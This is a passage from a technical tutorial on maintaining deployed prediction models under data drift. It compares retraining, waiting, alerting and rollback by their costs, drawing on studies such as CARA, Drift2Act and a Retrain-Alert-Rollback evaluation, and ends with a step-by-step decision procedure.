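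That comparison needs a trusted reference set, a collection of events with verified outcomes that the owner never uses for training and never replaces. Because the set ages, a correct update may score worse on it after a genuine change in the data, so a poor score should lead to a review rather than an automatic rejection. The owner can add newer verified sets alongside the original.

Limiting how much one update can change the model gives people time to notice a problem. A limit on the average change can miss a targeted one, because reversing the predictions for 1% of histories changes only 1% of all predictions. Lin and colleagues' measure for choosing what to replay could help. They compare the old and updated models on the same stored inputs and average only the largest 20% of the changes within each demonstration. They didn't test it against manipulation. Any such limit also slows legitimate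 adaptation, which would have kept errors high for longer at the start of the French lockdown, so the owner needs a way to approve a large update after checking the cause.

The owner can also limit how much any one source contributes to the training data. If a single customer's records make up at most 2% of the training weight, that customer can move an estimated share by at most two percentage points. This limit fails if one person controls many accounts.

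Running a frozen copy of the release version on the same live events as the updated model helps to locate the problem. If both models' errors rise, the behaviour or the data feed has probably changed. If only the updated model's errors rise, the update is the likely cause. Neither conclusion is reliable if someone has manipulated the recorded outcomes, so the owner needs to check a random sample of them independently.

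### Users who had adapted to the old errors

An update that makes a model more accurate can still worsen the combined results of the model and the people who check its work. Suppose a model makes 180 errors per 1,000 expense claims, 150 of them on foreign travel. Staff have learned this, so they check all foreign claims and correct those errors, and the other 30 reach customers. An updated model makes 150 errors, 60 on foreign travel and 90 elsewhere. If staff keep checking only the foreign claims, 90 errors reach customers, three times as many as before.

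Before an update, the owner can count the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and see where they are concentrated. Among candidates with similar accuracy, the one with the fewest new errors will usually disrupt users least. If the new errors are unavoidable, staff need to know where they are before the new version goes live. An update can also disrupt software that depends on the predictions, for example if the software still corrects a known bias that the update has removed.

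## How should one choose between retraining, waiting, alerting and rolling back?

After an alarm, the owner of a predictor can retrain it, wait, or alert someone to investigate while the current model keeps running. If a recent update caused the problem, the owner can also roll back to the earlier version. Žliobaitė, Budka and Stahl (2015), in *Towards cost-sensitive adaptation*, note that most adaptive methods assume an update is always desirable. They propose judging each update like an investment, by whether its return exceeds its cost.

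### Counting costs in errors

The comparison is easiest with every cost in the same unit, prediction errors. If retraining costs as much as $C$ errors and lowers the error rate by $g$ for the $H$ events until the next change, it saves

$$gH - C$$

In the running example, the error rate has risen from 0.18 to 0.30. Suppose retraining brings it back to 0.18 and costs as much as 500 errors. It then prevents 0.12 errors per event on average, so it breaks even after 500/0.12, or about 4,170 events. After subtracting the cost of retraining, the net gain is equivalent to 700 errors if the next change comes after 10,000 events, but there is a net loss equivalent to 140 errors if it comes after 3,000.

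The break-even point rises quickly if retraining recovers only part of the loss:

| Error rate after retraining | Events until retraining breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0.18 | 4,170 |
| 0.24 | 8,330 |
| 0.28 | 25,000 |
| 0.30 | never |

The new model may also be worse than the old one. If this happens with probability $q$ and causes $D$ extra errors before the owner withdraws the model, the expected saving is $(1-q)gH - C - qD$. A 10% chance of 500 extra errors raises the break-even point in the first row from 4,170 to about 5,090 events.

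The owner rarely knows $H$. If changes come at random, once every 10,000 events on average, the expected wait for the next one is always 10,000 events, however long ago the last one was. Past intervals between confirmed changes are therefore a reasonable guide to $H$. Intervals between alarms are a less reliable guide, because some alarms are false and one change can trigger several alarms.

The cost $C$ includes more than computing. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, also count the staff who collect and clean data and who deploy and maintain the model. Pham and colleagues note that retraining also requires labelling. Computing can be the smallest part of $C$. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Model Update Strategies for Supervised Learning in AIOps Solutions*, put the training cost of 13 daily retrains of a failure predictor at $8,069,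 but they seem to have multiplied seconds by an hourly price. At their rate of $0.504 an hour, the 16,011 seconds of training cost about $2.24.

Waiting makes sense if the extra events could change the decision. Suppose a test on 300 events finds that a new model's error rate is 0.10 lower than the old one's, with a standard error of 0.035. With 10,000 events to go, retraining has an expected net benefit equivalent to avoiding 500 errors. There is about an 8% chance that the true improvement is below 0.05, which is too small to justify retraining, but the expected loss from that risk is only about 12 errors. Keeping the old model for another 600 events would cause about 60 extra errors. Waiting is more useful when retraining is expected to roughly break even, because new evidence is then more likely to change the decision.

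### Fixed schedules and alarms

Many owners simply retrain at fixed intervals. Lyu and colleagues compared this with retraining after alarms, using records from Google and Alibaba computing clusters and from hard disks at the storage company Backblaze. The models predicted which jobs or disks would fail. Here are the results for two kinds of model on the disk data, with AUC as the measure of accuracy:

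| Strategy | Neural network: AUC (retrains) | Neural network: training time | Logistic regression: AUC (retrains) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 0.84 (0) | 437 s | 0.69 (0) |
| Retrained every month | 0.90 (17) | 8,720 s | 0.86 (17) |
| Retrained after DDM alarms | 0.90 (4) | 2,604 s | 0.85 (5) |
| Retrained after STEPD alarms | 0.90 (10) | 5,738 s | 0.85 (11) |
| Retrained after PERM alarms | 0.90 (7) | 12,403 s | 0.76 (1) |

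With DDM, the neural network needed less than a quarter of the retrains for almost the same accuracy. But an alarm-based strategy depends on how well its detector works. PERM missed most of the useful moments to retrain the logistic regression. With the neural network, it also took longer than monthly retraining, because it trains many extra models on shuffled data to test for a change.

Periodic retraining was the most accurate strategy in 11 of the 15 combinations of dataset and model type that Lyu and colleagues tested, although they recommend more sophisticated strategies. Retraining only when an alarm fires usually comes close with fewer retrains, which matters if each retrain is expensive. On the Google data, a random forest improved only from 0.96 to 0.97, whether it was retrained 13 times or three, so an owner who found retraining expensive might have skipped it altogether.

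### Rules that use the cost

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) presents CARA, a method that, unlike a calendar schedule or an ordinary detector, accounts for the cost of retraining. Each period adds either the cost of retraining or, if the owner keeps an old model, a "staleness cost". CARA looks for the retraining threshold or interval with the lowest total cost on past data.

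Regol and colleagues instead forecast the total future cost of retraining and of keeping the current model. They test each past model on all later periods and fit a simple regression that predicts a model's error rate from when it was trained, when it is used and how much the data have shifted. To be cautious, their method compares the 95th percentiles of the two cost forecasts rather than their averages.

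The table shows their results on the Electricity stream, where one unit of cost equals the number of predictions in one period. With 1,000 predictions per period, a retrain counts as much as 900 errors in the middle columns and 100 errors in the last two.

| Method | Retrains, high price | Total cost | Retrains, low price | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN at the 5% level | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
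| CARA | 0.0 | 2.78 | 0.33 | 2.73 |
| Forecasting method | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

ADWIN retrained equally often at both retraining costs, which was too often at the high one and not often enough at the low one. The forecasting method's advantage over CARA is convincing only at the low retraining cost. At the high one, neither CARA nor the best schedule ever retrained, so their overall costs should be identical, but the published figures differ by 0.10, which is more than the gap between CARA and the forecasting method.

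The forecasting method had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets, and CARA did slightly better on the other, flight delays. The forecasts rely on past patterns in how models lose accuracy, so they can't predict a first break like the French lockdown.

For slow drift, Regol and colleagues also give a limit on the number of retrains that needs no forecast. If one more period of data changes a model's error rate by at most $L$, and a retrain costs $\alpha$ units, the best schedule over $T$ periods contains at most $T - \sqrt{\alpha/L}$ retrains. With 20 periods and $L = 0.01$, this rules out retraining if it costs more than about 3.6 units. Direct arithmetic lowers that threshold to 1.1 units, because a retrain halfway through saves at most 0.10 per period for 11 periods, and further retrains save less each.

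Some owners have a limit on how often they can update instead of a known cost per update. *RCCDA* (Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues, 2025) handles this limit by keeping a running total. If the limit is one update in ten steps, each update adds 0.9 to the total and each step without one subtracts 0.1, but the total never falls below zero. The system updates only when the estimated gain exceeds the total plus 0.4, so a second update soon after the first needs a much larger estimated gain.

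In tests on photographs and drawings with simulated bursts of drift, the method reached 72.8% accuracy, compared with 65.1% for evenly spaced updates. When new kinds of image arrived slowly, it was barely ahead of the best alternative, at 72.0% against 71.7%. The proof that the method stays near its budget assumes perfect estimates of the gain. In the tests, the method estimated the gain from how far the loss had risen, so it could waste its budget on a stream that had simply become harder to predict.

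### Choosing among several responses

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) assigns costs of 12 units to retraining, 1.5 to a rollback, 0.3 to handing cases to a person and 0.05 to one label. Its system, Drift2Act, labels a small random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate. While the bound is below the owner's limit, the system uses only low-cost corrections. When the bound exceeds the limit, it hands cases to a person and schedules a rollback or retraining.

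Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor raises an alarm only after strong evidence of harm, whereas Drift2Act requires strong evidence of safety to keep the model running normally. Getting that evidence can take many labels. For the running example's original error rate of 0.18 and limit of 0.23, even a single check with Hoeffding's inequality needs about 600 labels. At Drift2Act's prices, those labels cost 30 units, more than two retrains.

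On a stream of tissue slides from different hospitals, Drift2Act cost 24.6 units and had no safety violations. Scheduled retraining cost 41.5 units and had nine violations, while raising alarms without acting on them cost 3.2 units and had 46 violations. Without the upper bound, Drift2Act cost 18.7 units and had seven violations. The researchers chose the prices used to calculate these costs. Handing cases over to staff always satisfies their safety rule, so an owner without staff to take those cases couldn't expect the same result.

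### The Retrain-Alert-Rollback study

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough comparison of responses. Its system retrains only if ADWIN has raised an alarm, about 1,890 labelled events are available from after the estimated change, and accuracy has fallen by at least five percentage points. If there are signs of a change but the other conditions are not met, the system sends an alert and keeps the current model.

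Every new model then goes through a trial. It first handles one event in five until 300 of those outcomes are known, then all events until another 600 outcomes are known. Throughout, the old model makes predictions in the background. The system rolls back if the new model is clearly worse than the old one, if it does worse than always guessing the most common class, or if the inputs look corrupted. To become permanent, the new model must also beat the old one by at least one standard deviation on the events that only one of them predicted correctly.

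The researchers ran the system on 13 streams. Eight were public streams, such as Electricity, forest cover types and flight delays, and the other five were altered versions with added changes or faults. Outcomes arrived 800 events late. The six alternatives were:

- doing nothing;
- retraining every 2,700 events;
- retraining after every ADWIN alarm;
- sending alerts without ever retraining;
- retraining after alarms, with a trial for each new model;
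- retraining after an alarm only if the expected saving exceeds the cost.

A policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus penalties for its actions. The penalty for an alert was 5%, and for a rollback 20%, of the penalty for a retrain.

Sadeghian and colleagues wrongly predicted that the three-response system would never be meaningfully worse than the alternatives. When a retrain was penalized as much as one error, periodic or alarm-triggered retraining had the best score, or tied for it, on every stream.

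At higher prices, the three-response system beat alarm-triggered retraining, periodic retraining and no response together on four streams:

| Stream | Lowest price of a retrain, in errors | Highest price, in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity with a temporary fault, then a new rule | 41 | 1,013 |
| Forest cover | 146 | 1,706 |
| Forest cover with gradually changing labels | 162 | 1,984 |
| Electricity with a sudden new rule | 237 | 961 |

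More frequent retraining works best below these ranges, and doing nothing works best above them. The running example's value of 500 errors is inside all four ranges, but the four streams come from only two original datasets. On the unaltered Electricity stream, some repeated runs produced such a range and others did not.

The ranges also leave out the strongest competitor, the cost-aware rule, which retrains after an alarm if $gH \ge C$, the same comparison as in the worked example. When one retraining counted as 10 errors or fewer, the rule beat the three-response system on 10 of the 13 streams. When it counted as 100 errors, the three-response system was ahead on five. When it counted as 1,000, the rule sometimes failed badly. On the forest cover stream, it almost stopped retraining, and accuracy fell to 42.5%. It had estimated $H$ from the average interval between alarms, which can be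 much shorter than the useful life of a new model.

Before the first added change in each of the five altered streams, the three-response system retrained one eighth to one third as often as alarm-triggered retraining did. On the Electricity stream with a sudden new rule, for example, it retrained twice per run before that change instead of 17 times. Some of those 17 retrains may have been useful, since the original data also drift. When a retrain counted as one error, the system scored lower than alarm-triggered retraining on four of the five streams. Nobody tested the system without its alerts, so their contribution is unknown.

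Rollback also did less than expected. In one test, the researchers corrupted some inputs of the flight-delay stream too subtly for the input checks to detect. In 22 of 30 runs, the system rolled back at least once after the corruption began. Its score was still 25,819 below that of alarm-triggered retraining, a gap equal to about 5% of the number of events in the stream. The test was unfavourable to rollback because the corruption lasted until the end of the stream, so a model trained on the corrupted data could remain better than an earlier one, as with the faulty thermometer.

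How long to block retraining after a rollback depends on the cause. In one test stream, a temporary fault ended 500 events before a real change. In all 30 runs, a fixed block of 5,000 events prevented retraining when the change came. Lifting the block after 200 clean events raised accuracy from 62.5% to 67.0%. The researchers designed this stream after an earlier one had shown no difference, so it shows only that the problem can occur.

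### What a trial costs

With each retrain counted as one error, removing the trial, and with it every rollback, improved the three-response system's score on 11 of the 13 streams. On forest cover, the score rose by 14,242, or 2.5% of the stream's events, and the system retrained 99 times per run instead of 61. Leaving aside alerts and rollbacks, the trial would therefore improve the score on that stream only if each retrain counted as more than about 370 errors.

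Caution is expensive because the old model keeps making errors while the new one is on trial. In the running example, suppose a good new model has an error rate of 0.18, a bad one has 0.40 and the old one has 0.30. The owner could run the first stage of the trial, or deploy the new model at once and let a CUSUM with the usual threshold look for a rise from 0.30 to 0.40:

| | Outcomes known at once | Outcomes 800 events late |
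|---|---|---|
| Errors a good model would have prevented without the trial | 144 | 221 |
| Extra errors from a bad model, with the trial | 30 | 46 |
| Extra errors from a bad model, deployed at once | 41 | 121 |
| Share of bad models needed for the trial to pay | 93% | 75% |

Immediate deployment with a quick rollback is therefore better unless most new models are bad. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful and ignores the option of ending a trial early. If a bad model could approve fraudulent payments, its owner has more reason to limit a new model's exposure.

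If predictions don't influence events, a silent trial causes fewer errors than sending real cases to the new model. Both models predict every event, but the owner uses only the old model's answers. A 300-event comparison therefore finishes after 300 events instead of 1,500. The trial adds 36 errors if the new model is good, because the owner keeps using the old one, and none if it is bad. If the new model lowers the error rate by only 0.02, the trial adds 6 errors and is worthwhile when more than about 13% of new models are bad. Sending real cases to the new model is necessary only when people react to the predictions.

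A trial can also reject a good model by mistake. Suppose the new model's error rate is 0.27, compared with 0.30 for the old one, and the two models' errors are independent. Under the study's rule for making a model permanent, a test on 600 events would reject the new model about 44% of the time, even though it would prevent 30 errors per thousand events. A longer trial makes this mistake less often but delays every good update. When outcomes arrive 800 events late, the study's full cycle from change to permanent replacement takes at least 6,390 events, so it is of little use on a stream that changes every 2,000.

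### A decision procedure

An owner can work through the following steps after an alarm:

1. Check for a faulty data feed and for an unannounced change to the model. If the feed is faulty, repair it instead of retraining. If the cause is unclear, alert someone who can find out. If a recent update caused the errors, roll back.

2. Train a fresh model on data from after the estimated change, and compare it with the frozen one on later events that neither has seen. In the running example, the owner could train on the first 700 events after the change and test on the next 300. If the fresh model is no better despite having enough data, keep the old one.

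3. Count the usable events, meaning those after the change with reliable outcomes. If there are too few for a full retrain, make a smaller update or wait. Set a date for the next check, so that waiting doesn't become permanent.

4. Multiply the improvement in the error rate by the expected number of events until the next change, then subtract the full cost of retraining. With an improvement of 0.10, 10,000 events to go and a cost of 500 errors, the net saving is 500 errors. With only 4,000 events to go, retraining would lose 100, so the owner should keep the old model. Repeat the calculation with a pessimistic improvement and a shorter horizon.

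5. Test the new model silently on live events if predictions don't affect what happens, and otherwise on a small share of cases. Choose the length of the trial and the rule for rejection in advance. If the improvement is large and a rollback takes only minutes, a short trial is enough.

6. Keep the old model, its settings and its software ready to run, and let it continue to predict in the background. Reset the detector's baseline. If the new model falls behind the old one on the same events, roll back and find the cause before retraining again.
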